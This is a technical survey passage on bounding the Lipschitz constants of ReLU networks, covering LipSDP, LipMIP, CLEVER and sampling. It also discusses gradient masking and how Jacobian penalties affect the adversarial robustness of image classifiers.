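Over the whole square, all three ReLUs of the small network are undecided. If their slopes are a1, a2 and a3, the margin's gradient is (a1 + 9a3 − a2, a1 + 9a3 + a2). The first entry lies between −1 and 10 and the second between 0 and 11, so the gradient's norm is at most that of (10, 11), which is 14.87. The true maximum is lower, at 14.21, because no input has the gradient (10, 11). The first entry is 10 only if h2 is off, and the second is 11 only if h2 is on.

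Semidefinite programming avoids some of this loss by keeping track of how the changes inside the network are related. Take any two inputs, and let t and r be the changes in x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 from one to the other. Let d1, d2 and d3 be the resulting changes in h1, h2 and h3. A ReLU's output moves in the same direction as its input and never further, so the products d1(t − d1), d2(r − d2) and d3(t − d3) cannot be negative. The program searches for non-negative weights on these products that prove the smallest possible bound. For the small network, the weights 20, 2 and 180 work:

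200‖Δx‖² − ‖Δf‖² = 20 d1(t − d1) + 2 d2(r − d2) + 180 d3(t − d3) + (10t − d1 − 9d3)² + 18(d1 − d3)² + (r − d2)² + 99r²

No term on the right can be negative, so the output change is at most √200 ≈ 14.14 times the input change, and this bound is exact. Fazlyab and colleagues introduced the method, LipSDP, in 2019.

Semidefinite bounds are usually not exact, partly because they allow combinations of ReLU states that no input produces. Suppose f1 were 9h3 − h1. Whenever h3 is on, x1 + x2 exceeds 1.9, so h1 is on too and the slope along each input is 8. A method that treats the ReLUs as independent could combine h3 on with h1 off and return 9. *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) defines the formal global Lipschitz constant as the maximum over all combinations, whether or not an input can produce them. This constant does not depend on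 the biases, although they determine which combinations can occur.

### Why nobody has a fast exact method

Jordan and Dimakis proved in 2020 that even an approximate answer is hard to guarantee. They related the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network to the maximum independent set of a graph, the largest set of nodes of which no two are connected. This is one of the hardest quantities to approximate. Their theorem assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve. Let d be the length of the network's description, which grows at least in proportion to the numbers of inputs and neurons. Then no algorithm with polynomial running time can guarantee an answer within a factor of about d of the truth. (Strictly, the factor is d^(1−c) for any small positive c.)

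The theorem applies to networks with one output, when input changes are measured by the maximum norm or the sum of absolute values. For Euclidean length, Virmaux and Scaman had already shown that the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard to compute. Both results concern the worst case over all networks, so an estimate may still be good for a particular trained network, but no fast method can guarantee a good estimate for every network.

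For networks with one hidden layer, Wang and colleagues show that the result of a semidefinite program is at most 1.25 times the formal constant for the Euclidean norm and at most 1.79 times for the maximum norm. This does not contradict the hardness theorem, because the formal constant can be well above the true one.

### The exact method

LipMIP, the method of Jordan and Dimakis, finds the largest gradient norm by solving a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. LipMIP gives each ReLU a variable that must be 0 (off) or 1 (on), and writes the network's forward and backward passes as constraints.

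In the small network, the number z entering h3 is x1 + x2 − 1.9, which lies between −3.9 and 0.1 on the square. Two inequalities tie it to the on-off variable:

−3.9(1 − a) ≤ z ≤ 0.1a

If a is 1, z cannot be negative, and if a is 0, z cannot be positive. At z = 0 both values are allowed, which matches the two slopes at a kink. (The paper's appendix prints these inequalities with the bounds in the wrong places. Taken literally, they would never allow h3 to be off.) In a deeper network, the backward pass also multiplies each on-off variable by a derivative w coming from the layer above. If w is known to lie between l and u, with l ≤ 0 ≤ u, four linear inequalities force the product y to equal aw:

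- y ≥ la and y ≤ ua
- y ≥ w − u(1 − a) and y ≤ w − l(1 − a)

The first line forces y to be 0 when a = 0, and the second forces y to equal w when a = 1. Bound propagation supplies l and u.

A standard solver then searches the on-off combinations. It first lets every a take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an ordinary linear program whose solution is an upper bound. It then splits the problem into two cases, one with a chosen ReLU on and one with it off, solves a linear program for each, and continues to split. Whenever the upper bound for a group of combinations falls below the best gradient norm found so far, the solver discards the group. When input changes are measured in the maximum norm, bound propagation gives 21 for the margin of the small network. The solver lowers this to the true value of 20, because h2 cannot be both on and off at the same input.

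A network with 60 ReLUs has up to about 10¹⁸ combinations of active and inactive units, so in the worst case the exact search takes time exponential in the number of ReLUs. Stopping the search early still gives an upper bound. On one set of synthetic networks, the exact answer took 60 seconds on average. The bound was 70% too high after 15 seconds and 9% too high after 51 seconds.

### Sampling against the exact value

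Jordan and Dimakis used LipMIP to measure the errors of other methods. They trained 20 networks with three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. For each network, they tested 20 regions, in each of which every pixel value could vary by up to 0.1 from a random centre. They also trained networks with ten inputs on synthetic data and used the whole unit cube as the region. The methods estimated the largest l1 norm of the gradient in each region, which is the right quantity for an attacker who can change every input a little. Random sampling used 1,000 points per region, and CLEVER, the extreme-value method of the previous section, used 512,000.

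| Method | Guarantee | Error, digits | Time, digits | Error, synthetic | Time, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Lower bound | −42% | 0.33 s | −33% | 0.30 s |
| CLEVER | None | −37% | 21 s | +28% | 1.8 s |
| LipMIP | Exact | 0 | 69 s | 0 | 39 s |
| LipMIP's first linear program | Upper bound | +39% | 0.23 s | +362% | 0.03 s |
| FastLip (bound propagation) | Upper bound | +63% | 0.002 s | +388% | 0.001 s |
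| LipSDP | See below | +114% | 21 s | +39% | 2.7 s |
| SeqLip | None | +120% | 0.02 s | +99% | 0.02 s |
| Product of layer norms | Upper bound | +213% | under 1 ms | +997% | under 1 ms |

Underestimating the constant overstates the safe radius. On the digit networks, the average sampled maximum was 58% of the true value, which would overstate the radius by a factor of 1.7. For CLEVER, the factor is 1.6. The proof no longer guarantees safety throughout the overstated radius, though an attack does not necessarily exist within it.

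Drawing more samples would have helped very little on the digit networks, because uniform samples in 784 dimensions rarely land in a small steep piece. CLEVER's estimate is never below the largest norm among its samples, so even the largest of 512,000 norms was at least 37% too low on average. This is at most five percentage points closer to the true maximum than the largest of 1,000 norms.

On the synthetic networks, by contrast, CLEVER's fitted curve extended too far beyond the samples and overestimated the true worst case by 28% on average, which would make the radius about 22% too small. The fit does not indicate in advance whether the estimate will be too high or too low. The errors are also averages, so some individual estimates may have been too low even where the average was too high.

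LipSDP, SeqLip and the layer product all bound the Euclidean length of the gradient. SeqLip is a heuristic that looks for the worst on-off pattern between each pair of neighbouring layers. Jordan and Dimakis multiplied the results of all three methods by the square root of the number of inputs to bound the l1 norm. This conversion is valid but exact only if all entries of the gradient have the same size, so it causes some of the error in their figures. Jordan and Dimakis also used the variant called LipSDP-Network and listed it as an upper bound, but Wang and colleagues report that later work by Pauli and colleagues found cases where it isn't one. The slightly looser LipSDP-Neuron is a valid upper bound.

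In a second experiment, Jordan and Dimakis measured input changes by the sum of their absolute values. On a digit network, random sampling gave estimates that were 44% too low on balls of radius 0.1 and 35% too low on balls of radius 0.2, so sampling falls short under more than one norm. LipSDP's error rose to over 16,000%. Most of this error probably comes from an unnecessary conversion. The relevant norm is now the gradient's largest absolute entry, which never exceeds its Euclidean length, but the paper describes multiplying by the square root of 784, or 28, in this case too. Without that factor, the bound would be about six times the true value instead of 162 times.

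In an experiment on a small network, the absolute errors of the estimates grew during training. An estimator that looks accurate on a freshly initialized network may therefore be much less accurate once the network is trained.

### More samples and deeper networks

Nazarov and colleagues repeated the digit benchmark in 2025 with more samples and several network sizes. They compared uniform sampling with their adaptive method.

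| ReLUs per hidden layer | Samples | Uniform | Adaptive | LipMIP | LipSDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5,000 | 77.08 | 77.08 | 77.09 | 100.8 |
| 8, 8 | 10,000 | 79.02 | 79.02 | 79.25 | 104.7 |
| 20, 20 | 150,000 | 277.2 | 290.1 | 349.7 | 479.5 |
| 8, 8, 8 | 100,000 | 89.87 | 89.87 | 114.5 (stopped) | 126.0 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 100,000 | 94.15 | 94.15 | 519.7 (stopped) | 429.1 |

On the smallest network, the sampled estimate was only 0.007% below the true maximum. That network has eight ReLUs and so at most 256 on-off patterns, which means 5,000 samples can easily reach all the large linear regions. With 16 ReLUs, there are up to 65,536 patterns, and the estimate was 0.3% too low. With 40 ReLUs in two layers, there are up to about a trillion, and the estimate from uniform sampling was 20.7% too low. Adaptive sampling reduced this error to 17.0% but took almost four times as long.

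Even these errors are favourable to sampling, because Nazarov and colleagues ran each method five times and kept the highest lower bound. The shortfall of 20.7% therefore took 750,000 samples over five runs, rather than the 150,000 used in one. The exact method, LipMIP, was also faster on this network, taking 6 seconds compared with 12 for one run of uniform sampling and 45 for one run of adaptive sampling.

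LipMIP ran out of time on the last two networks, so their true values are known only to within a range. For the network with three hidden layers, the true value lies between the sampled 89.87 and 114.5, the upper bound at which the solver stopped. Sampling was therefore at most 22% too low. For the deepest network, LipSDP gives the better upper bound, 4.6 times the sampled value, so the sampled value could be almost exact or less than a quarter of the true value.

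This gap means that LipSDP is at most 356% too high, because the true worst case is at least as large as the sampled value. Nazarov and colleagues mistakenly take the gap as evidence that LipSDP is "at least 356% higher" than it should be. Both sampling methods returned the same number to five decimals, but this does not show that they found the maximum. The norm is constant on each linear piece, so identical values suggest that both methods ended in the same piece, and both could have missed a smaller, steeper one.

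### Random networks are the easy case

Nazarov and colleagues also tested untrained networks with layers of 64 ReLUs, where sampling was much more accurate. With 50,000 samples, the estimates closely followed the exact values, while LipSDP's bounds were far too high.

Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023) proved the first sharp result, for networks with a single hidden layer, in *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks*. With suitably scaled random weights, the Euclidean Lipschitz constant over the whole input space is √d up to a fixed factor, where d is the number of inputs. With the scaling most software uses, it doesn't depend on d. For deeper networks, their upper and lower bounds differed by a factor that grows exponentially with depth. With ten hidden layers, the upper bound contains a factor of (3√2)¹⁰, or about 1.9 million.

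Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, closed most of this gap. For very wide networks with L hidden layers and no biases, they proved that the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is √(d ln(eL)), again up to a fixed factor. The gradient at a fixed input has length about √d, so the worst case is larger by a factor of only about √ln(eL), which is 1.8 for ten layers and 2.4 for a hundred. The same holds for every p-norm on the input with p of at least 2, including the maximum norm. If the biases are random too, the upper bound grows with √L instead.

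In a random network, one input is enough to estimate the worst case only when p is at least 2. For p = 1, input changes are measured by the sum of their absolute values, and the relevant norm is the gradient's largest entry. At a typical input, the entries behave roughly like independent normal numbers, and the largest of 3,072 is about four times the typical size. But Dirksen and colleagues show that the worst case is on the order of √d times the typical size, or about 55 times when d = 3,072. So at some input, a single entry is about as large as the Euclidean norm of a typical gradient.

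These theorems describe networks at initialization, and training changes the constant a great deal. In Khromov and Singh's 2023 experiments, the largest norm on the training data grew 63-fold during training for a network with layers of 256 neurons and 40-fold for one with layers of 65,536. So good agreement on untrained networks is not evidence that sampling works on trained ones.

### The case for the sampled maximum

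Khromov and Singh nevertheless argue that the largest norm on the training data is a faithful estimate for trained networks. They are interested in the largest norm on or near realistic inputs, which they call the effective Lipschitz constant, rather than the largest norm over all possible inputs.

Their clearest test has two inputs and three classes. They trained a ReLU network until it classified every training point correctly, then compared three numbers:

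- The largest norm at the training points was 135.8.
- The largest norm among a million points spread over the whole square from −5 to 5 was 144.2.
- The product of the layer norms was 389.1.

The largest norm at the training points was within 6% of the largest found by the dense search. The dense search also gives only a lower bound on the true maximum, but with two inputs the bound is a good one. With 95% confidence, the norm exceeds 144.2 on at most 0.0003% of the square, an area equal to that of a smaller square about 0.017 on a side. The network was steepest near its decision boundary, where the training points also lie.

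The experiment's design helped the sampled estimate, however, because the three classes overlapped. Some training points lay among those of another class, and the network could classify them all correctly only if its output changed sharply around those points. This put steep slopes right next to the training data. A maximum over data points would still miss a steep region far from the data.

Larger experiments gave similar results. For a classifier of short one-dimensional signals, Khromov and Singh added the test set and random mixtures of examples to the training data, and the maximum norm stayed much closer to its value on the training data alone than to the layer product. For a ResNet18 on ImageNet, they took the 1,000 images with the largest norms and computed the norm at a million mixtures of them. The distribution of norms shifted upwards by a factor of less than two, though the largest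 norm may have risen by more.

Adversarial attacks on CIFAR-10 images also raised the maximum Jacobian norm only slightly. But these attacks are designed to change the prediction rather than to find a large Jacobian norm, so they are a weak search for the worst case. In the paper, ratios of output change to input change between pairs of data points gave lower estimates than the Jacobian norms. Two images are usually far apart, so the ratio averages over steep and flat stretches of the function between them.

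For a ResNet50, the layer product exceeded the sampled maximum by about 40 orders of magnitude. An excess factor of 6.3 per layer is enough to produce this over 50 layers. The product was already around 10²⁷ before training. For a standard vision transformer there is no such bound at all, because the attention layers multiply parts of the input by one another and can become arbitrarily steep for large inputs. (On a bounded region the constant is still finite.)

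An upper bound this large is useless, and the sampled maximum is certainly a better guide to how the network behaves on photographs. But this does not show that the sampled maximum, which is a lower bound, is close to the true constant. If the true constant were a thousand times the sampled maximum, the layer product would still be 37 orders of magnitude too high. Khromov and Singh have no exact value for any of their large networks, and their test points are limited to data, mixtures of data and adversarially perturbed data.

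This also explains why their results look so much better than those of Jordan and Dimakis, who searched for the worst input in a full 784-dimensional region around a random centre. The ImageNet evidence is more relevant for comparing how sensitive two models are on ordinary images. Calculating a safe radius requires the largest norm in the ball around an image, so the measured shortfalls of around 40% are more relevant for that purpose, although nobody knows the corresponding figure for a ResNet50.

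### How far certified bounds reach now

If sampling cannot provide a guarantee, the alternative is to tighten certified bounds on larger networks. In 2025 tests by Nazarov and colleagues on networks with 64 ReLUs per layer, LipMIP could handle only 3 layers in 60 seconds, compared with 9 for LipSDP and 11 for adaptive sampling.

LipSDP slows down as networks get deeper because it solves for the weights of all ReLUs at once, in one large matrix. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) splits this into one small problem per layer, and each layer passes the next a single matrix that summarizes the layers so far. The total time then grows only in proportion to the number of layers.

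The method also uses the ball to determine the slopes of some ReLUs. At each layer, it computes each ReLU's input at the centre of the ball and a certified limit on how far that input can move within the ball. If the input cannot reach zero, the ReLU cannot switch, so its slope is known.

In the small network at (0.8, 0.3), the inputs to the three ReLUs are 1.1, 0.5 and −0.8. Within a ball of radius 0.3, each can change by at most 0.3 × √2 ≈ 0.42, so none reaches zero. The network is therefore affine throughout the ball, and the certified bound of 1.414 is exact.

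Local upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant can come very close to the lower bound. Xu and Sivaranjani tested a randomly generated network with 30 layers of 128 neurons. The Jacobian norm at the centre of their region, which is a lower bound on the constant, was 0.0015, while the layer product was 3.07 × 10¹⁰. As they shrank the region's radius from 5 to 1/3125, the certified upper bound fell by many orders of magnitude and approached the norm at the centre. When the two are nearly equal, the Jacobian norm cannot be much larger anywhere else in the region. They were nearly equal only on small balls, though, and the network was untrained.

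On a network with 60 layers of 120 neurons, the most accurate version of Xu and Sivaranjani's method gave a bound more than a billion times smaller than the bound from a variant of LipSDP that splits the network into blocks of ten layers. Their largest test networks had 70 layers of 120 neurons, or about 8,400 neurons in total, but a single early layer of a ResNet50 has nearly a hundred times as many. The method so far handles only fully connected networks, and they leave convolutional and residual networks, the usual designs for images, to future work.

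The gain was smaller but still useful on a trained network. This network was a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, and it was trained with a penalty on its Jacobian. Replacing its layer product of 236 with certified local bounds around each of 20 images made the average certified radius 6.1 times as large.

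## Whether a small norm means that a model resists attack

A certified upper bound on the margin's Lipschitz constant rules out every attack within the safe radius. Most people who report a small Jacobian norm have only its values at tested inputs, not such a bound, and they take small values as a sign that the model is hard to attack. This is wrong for models with gradient masking, whose gradients are zero or useless at almost every input even though their outputs are easy to change. For other models the norm is informative about attacks, but it doesn't account for the margin or for changes in slope on the way to the decision boundary.

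### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, gave a simple counterexample to CLEVER, the score that estimates a safe radius from gradients at random points around an input. The network first rounds every input value up to a multiple of 1/255:

h(x) = ceil(255x)/255,

where ceil rounds up to a whole number. On a scale from 0 to 1, image files already store pixel values as multiples of 1/255, so the rounding leaves them as they are. The network is as accurate as before, and any attack image that someone has saved as an ordinary file still works. But h is flat almost everywhere, so by the chain rule the gradient of the whole network is zero almost everywhere too.

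Suppose the small network rounds its inputs in this way. At (0.8, 0.3), x2 becomes 77/255 and the margin is 0.604. Every gradient that CLEVER samples is zero, so the score rises to its cap, the sampling radius, which Weng and colleagues set to 5. But lowering x2 by 0.304 changes the prediction.

A staircase function has jumps and therefore no finite Lipschitz constant, so CLEVER's theory does not cover it. Goodfellow fixes the example by replacing each jump with a short, steep ramp, which makes the network Lipschitz continuous, as the theory requires. If the ramps are narrow enough, random samples will miss them, and the sampled gradients will still be zero even though the true Lipschitz constant is very large.

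To hide the gradient from CLEVER on images, the ramps must be extremely narrow. In Goodfellow's illustration they take up a fifth of each step. At that width, about a fifth of an image's thousands of pixels would be on a ramp at any sampled point, each with five times its original slope. The gradient norm would typically be √5 ≈ 2.2 times that of the original network, so CLEVER's score would fall instead of rising. The 512,000 samples around a CIFAR-10 image contain 1.6 billion pixel values, and to keep all of them off the ramps, the ramps must take up well under a billionth of each step, which makes them too narrow to distinguish from jumps in 32-bit arithmetic.

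Masking can also be unintentional. A sigmoid unit outputs a value between 0 and 1, and in 32-bit arithmetic that value rounds to exactly 1 once the input exceeds about 17. Software that computes the derivative as s(1 − s), where s is the output, then returns zero. Goodfellow cites a 2017 case in which saturated units like this misled tests based on attacks. Hoffman and colleagues saw a similar effect with defensive distillation, which trains a network with its logits divided by a temperature, here 100. The network appeared robust when they attacked it at the normal temperature of 1, where the softmax saturates, but fragile when they attacked it at 100.

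Goodfellow's broader argument about finite precision is less convincing. A computer stores outputs with a limited number of digits, so every computed function that isn't constant changes in tiny jumps and, strictly speaking, isn't Lipschitz continuous. But automatic differentiation applies derivative rules to the network's operations, not to those jumps. Ordinary rounding error therefore doesn't make gradients vanish, although saturation can.

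In all of these cases, someone who obtains a high CLEVER score cannot tell from it whether the model is robust or its gradients have disappeared.

### The reply from CLEVER's developers

*On Extensions of CLEVER*, the developers' reply from October 2018, points out that CLEVER always differentiates the logits, so a saturated softmax cannot hide the gradient. This is right, but saturated sigmoid units inside the network, which were Goodfellow's example, can still hide it.

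They also argue that CLEVER samples many points around the image, so some are likely to fall outside a region of masked gradients. This should work when the masking affects only a small neighbourhood of each data point. But a staircase masks gradients across the whole input space, so sampling around the image does not avoid the masking.

Their main answer is a substitute gradient, which they take from earlier work on attacks. For a layer h that changes its input only slightly, the backward pass treats h as the identity:

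gradient of f(h(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at h(x).

For the small network with rounded inputs, this restores the margin's gradient norm of 2 at (0.8, 0.3). The margin divided by this norm is 0.302, close to the true distance of 0.304.

In the reply's experiment, a 121-layer DenseNet classified 100 ImageNet photographs after either JPEG compression or a reduction from 8 to 3 bits per colour value. With the substitute gradient, the average scores were 19% to 28% lower than without either transformation. The masking no longer inflated the scores, as the developers wanted to show.

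However, the substitute gradient describes the network behind the transformation, and the transformation itself can amplify a change. Reducing values to 3 bits leaves only eight levels, 32 units apart on the scale from 0 to 255. If an attacker lowers a pixel value from 96 to 95, the network receives 64 instead of 96. The substitute gradient predicts the effect of a change of 1, but the actual change is 32. The score is therefore not even an estimate of a safe radius for the complete system. (The developers call what it measures "intrinsic" robustness.)

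They also say that CLEVER is meant for designers who know how their network processes its input. Goodfellow had already accepted that the estimates might be reasonable if the user knows about the masking and removes it. The two sides therefore agree on more than the exchange suggests, but the objection about silent failure still holds because the method needs a person to notice the masking first.

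### Checks that expose masked gradients

The quickest check for gradient masking is to count the tested inputs whose gradient is exactly zero. The share is 100% for the network with rounded inputs. A high share is a reason to check further but does not prove masking, since the function may actually be flat at those inputs. For example, the original small network has a zero Jacobian on a quarter of the square, and small input changes inside that quarter do not change its output.

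Finite differences at several step sizes can distinguish the two cases. The table shows the slope of the margin at (0.8, 0.3) as x2 increases.

| Step | Original network | With rounded inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic differentiation | 2 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 2.35 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 2.04 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 2.00 |

If automatic differentiation returns zero but finite differences over longer steps give a consistent, clearly nonzero value, the model has a real slope that the computed gradient does not reflect. The steps should range up to the size of the attacks being considered.

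In a model with thousands of inputs, the direction of the step also matters, because the output barely changes along most random directions. Since a masked gradient cannot provide a good direction, one can instead step towards an image of another class, along a substitute gradient, or along the gradient of a similar model without masking.

Attacking the network is the most direct check. If the gradients are informative, an attack that uses them should do about as well as one that only queries the outputs. If the query-only attack succeeds within a limit on the size of the change where the gradient-based attack fails, gradient masking is a likely cause. Finlay and Oberman tested their networks this way in 2019 because earlier defences built on small gradients had turned out to rely on masking. They ran four attacks, including one that uses no gradients, on 1,000 images and kept the smallest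 successful change for each image. The gradient-based PGD attack found the smallest change for most images, but one of the other three did better for a significant portion.

Since 2020, the usual tool for testing robustness has been AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in their paper on parameter-free attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as a combination of four attacks: two improved versions of PGD, one that searches for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack, which needs only the model's scores. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to re-test more than 50 defended models and found that published results often overstated robustness by more than ten percentage points.

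A network's measured accuracy under attack depends heavily on which attack is used. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one CIFAR-10 network was 51.3% accurate under a 50-step PGD attack but 42.4% accurate under AutoAttack, when both attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8/255.

Even an ordinary network can mask its gradients on a few images. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) attacked a standard ResNet50 on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. A ten-step PGD attack failed on 0.25% of them, or about 25. The l1 norm of the loss gradient averaged 0.03 on those photographs, compared with 3,021 on the rest. They would have seemed the safest by far if judged by gradient norm, but AutoAttack succeeded on all 10,000. Their gradients were probably small because the loss had saturated.

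None of these checks can prove that a model is robust. A successful attack gives an upper limit on the distance to the decision boundary, while a failed attack may only mean that the attack was too weak. A quick way to test the attack is to keep increasing the size of the perturbation it is allowed to make. If accuracy doesn't eventually fall to zero, the attack is not working.

### From a slope to a finite step

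A correct gradient can still give the wrong distance to the decision boundary, because it describes an infinitesimal change and an attack takes a finite step. Consider the small network at (0.3, −0.35). It predicts class 2 with a margin of 0.65, and the margin's gradient has length 1.414, so the estimated distance is 0.65 / 1.414 = 0.46. But h1 switches on 0.035 away, and the gradient's length then rises to 2. The boundary is therefore 0.35 away, and an attacker needs a step about a quarter smaller than the estimate.

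Finlay and Oberman turned this problem into a condition. Let g(x) be the margin, ‖∇g(x)‖ the dual norm of its gradient, and ω(ε) the largest amount by which the margin can fall below its linear prediction within a distance ε. No change of length up to ε can alter the prediction if

g(x) ≥ ε‖∇g(x)‖ + ω(ε).

A model therefore needs a large margin, a small gradient and a small linearization error. Reducing the gradient alone is not enough, because the margin may shrink with it.

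At (0.3, −0.35), ω(ε) is 1.414ε − 0.05 once ε exceeds 0.035, and the condition guarantees a radius of 0.247. The local Lipschitz constant gives a radius of 0.65/2 = 0.325, which is closer to the true radius at this point.

In large networks, ω has to be estimated by sampling, so the bound is no longer guaranteed. For one CIFAR-10 network, Finlay and Oberman's estimate implied that attacks of size 2/255 would cause errors on at most 19.4% of the images, but their own attacks caused errors on 24.9%. They acknowledge that the bound fails on some images because ω is hard to estimate.

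The second-order version of CLEVER in *On Extensions of CLEVER* handles the changing slope through the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. If b is the length of the margin's gradient at x and a is the largest spectral norm of its Hessian within a ball of radius R, the margin after a change δ is at least g(x) − b‖δ‖ − ½a‖δ‖². Setting this to zero and solving for the length of δ gives the safe radius

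(−b + √(b² + 2a·g(x)))/a,

again capped at R. The method estimates a by power iteration at random points and an extreme-value fit.

In a test on a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, the first- and second-order scores were similar, and the CW attack needed a change that was on average four to seven times as large as either, so both scores were conservative for that network. But sampling the Hessian does not overcome masking, because the second derivatives of a staircase are also zero. The formula also requires a smooth network. In a ReLU network, the Hessian is zero wherever it exists, so the formula reduces to the margin divided by the gradient norm, which gives the misleading 0.46 in the example above.

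Training methods that rely on a single gradient can also fail when the slope changes. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, moves every pixel by the full permitted amount in the direction that increases the loss. If the loss were linear, this would be the best attack. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, networks trained on FGSM images with a limit of 4/255 kept 61.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at that limit. Networks trained with a limit of 8/255 had 84.9% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under attack. The usual explanation is that the loss becomes so curved around the training images that a single step no longer finds the harmful changes.

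Too much smoothness can make a network less robust. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks on attacked images using smooth replacements for ReLU with adjustable curvature, such as ln(1 + e^(αz))/α, whose second derivative peaks at α/4. Accuracy under AutoAttack was highest when the peak was between 4 and 10, and it fell on either side of that range. They attribute the decline at high curvature to the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights. That is the curvature they measured, so the study doesn't show how curved the networks were as functions of their inputs. They trained only one network per setting.

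### What happens when training reduces the norm

The best evidence that norms matter comes from experiments that reduce them on purpose. In *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018) further trained existing networks with a penalty on the Frobenius norm of the logits' Jacobian. They then measured how far the DeepFool attack had to move each image to change its classification. DeepFool repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps to the nearest predicted boundary. The table gives their results for handwritten digits, with distances as a share of the image's Euclidean length.

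| Training | Mean Jacobian norm | Mean DeepFool distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 20.7% |
| Adversarial | 0.141 | 22.4% |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.0315 | 34.2% |
| Both | 0.0301 | 36.3% |

The penalty reduced the norm by a factor of 4.4 but increased the distance by a factor of only 1.7. If the margins had stayed the same, a linear estimate would predict similar factors for both. The penalty probably also reduced the margins, since shrinking all the logits is an easy way to lower the norm. Adversarial training increased the distance slightly without changing the mean norm on the original images, but it lowered the norm on images that DeepFool had altered from 0.188 to 0.143.

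On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised the mean distance from 1.2% to 3.4% of the image's norm without reducing accuracy. These results were encouraging in 2018, but the study tested only DeepFool, FGSM and an attack that changes a few pixels, all of which use the network's own derivatives.

Hoffman and colleagues tested stronger attacks in 2019. On CIFAR-10, their penalty reduced the Jacobian norm from 115.1 to 4.0, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 76.8% to 75.4%. They report that one can typically double the distance an attack needs without losing much accuracy. That doubling is not directly comparable with the 29-fold drop in the norm, because the networks they attacked also had weight decay, which by itself lowered the norm to 29.4. With weight decay, dropout and the Jacobian penalty together, the norm was 5.2. Even so, the distance evidently grew by much less than the norm fell.

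Their penalty also outperformed adversarial training on handwritten digits, but the comparison favored the penalty. The adversarial training used FGSM changes of at most 0.01 per pixel, whereas the PGD attack could change each pixel by up to 0.125. On CIFAR-10, combining the penalty with adversarial training gave mixed results against PGD, and the CW attack, which they had not tuned, failed on some images at any distance.

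Finlay and Oberman compared their penalty on the loss gradient with a stronger form of adversarial training. Under attacks of 8/255 per pixel value on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network misclassified 46.0% of the images, compared with 58.7% for their best penalized network. But it made more errors on unaltered images, 16.3% compared with 9.0%, and took more than twice as long to train. On ImageNet, the penalty helped much less against larger attacks. Counting a prediction as wrong only if the correct class was not among the top five, it reduced the error from 90.2% to 52.8% at 2/255, but only from 98.9% to 95.9% at 8/255.

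These studies predate AutoAttack. In 2024, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used AutoAttack to test a penalty on the l1 norm of the loss gradient, which is the right norm for an attacker who can change every pixel by a small amount. They trained Swin transformers, a type of vision transformer, on ImageNet. The table shows accuracy without an attack and under AutoAttack.

| Training | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
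|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

This is strong evidence that reducing gradients on unaltered images can produce real robustness. The penalized network was trained without attacked images, and each training step took 63% as long as with adversarial training. The gap between the two methods widens as the attack grows, as expected if the penalty controls the slope at the image and adversarial training also controls the network's behavior further away.

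The result depended heavily on the activation function. When trained with the penalty, a ResNet50 with ReLUs reached only 16.9% accuracy on unaltered images and 6.8% under AutoAttack. Replacing ReLU with the smooth function GELU raised accuracy under attack to 30.0%, close to the 32.6% from adversarial training. The researchers suggest that gradient descent cannot reliably reduce the penalty in a ReLU network because the input gradient jumps at every kink. Finlay and Oberman had some success with ReLU networks, possibly because their finite differences span nearby kinks.

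Wu and Li gave a theoretical reason for such penalties. In *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (Wu and Li, 2024), they replace the worst loss within a distance ε by its linear approximation. When the attacker can change each input by ε, this approximation is at most

loss(x) + ε × (sum of the absolute entries of the logits' Jacobian),

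if the loss is cross-entropy. Training with this penalty therefore minimizes an upper limit on the approximate worst loss. The actual worst loss can be higher, because the linear approximation ignores every change of slope.

### How well norms rank models

A large difference in norm usually separates robust networks from vulnerable ones. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared three pairs of published ImageNet networks. The ordinary networks had mean l1 gradient norms between 2,408 and 3,892, and AutoAttack at 4/255 reduced their accuracy to zero. The adversarially trained ones had norms between 34 and 57 and kept accuracies of 35% to 60% under the same attack.

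When the difference in gradient norm between two models is smaller, the model with the larger norm can be the more robust one. The adversarially trained Swin transformer had a slightly higher mean gradient norm than the best network trained with the gradient penalty, yet it was more robust, at 56.1% against 52.5%. Its gradients were smaller in many places, which the mean does not show.

Zhang and colleagues claim that their Fisher norm correlates strongly with vulnerability to attack. Their June 2026 experiments also estimate the Lipschitz constant. The last two columns give the share of attacks that succeeded, with a limit of 8/255 and 20 steps.

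| Network and data | Lipschitz estimate | Fisher norm | CW | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121, CIFAR-10 | 0.47 | 2.18 | 54.6% | 94.8% |
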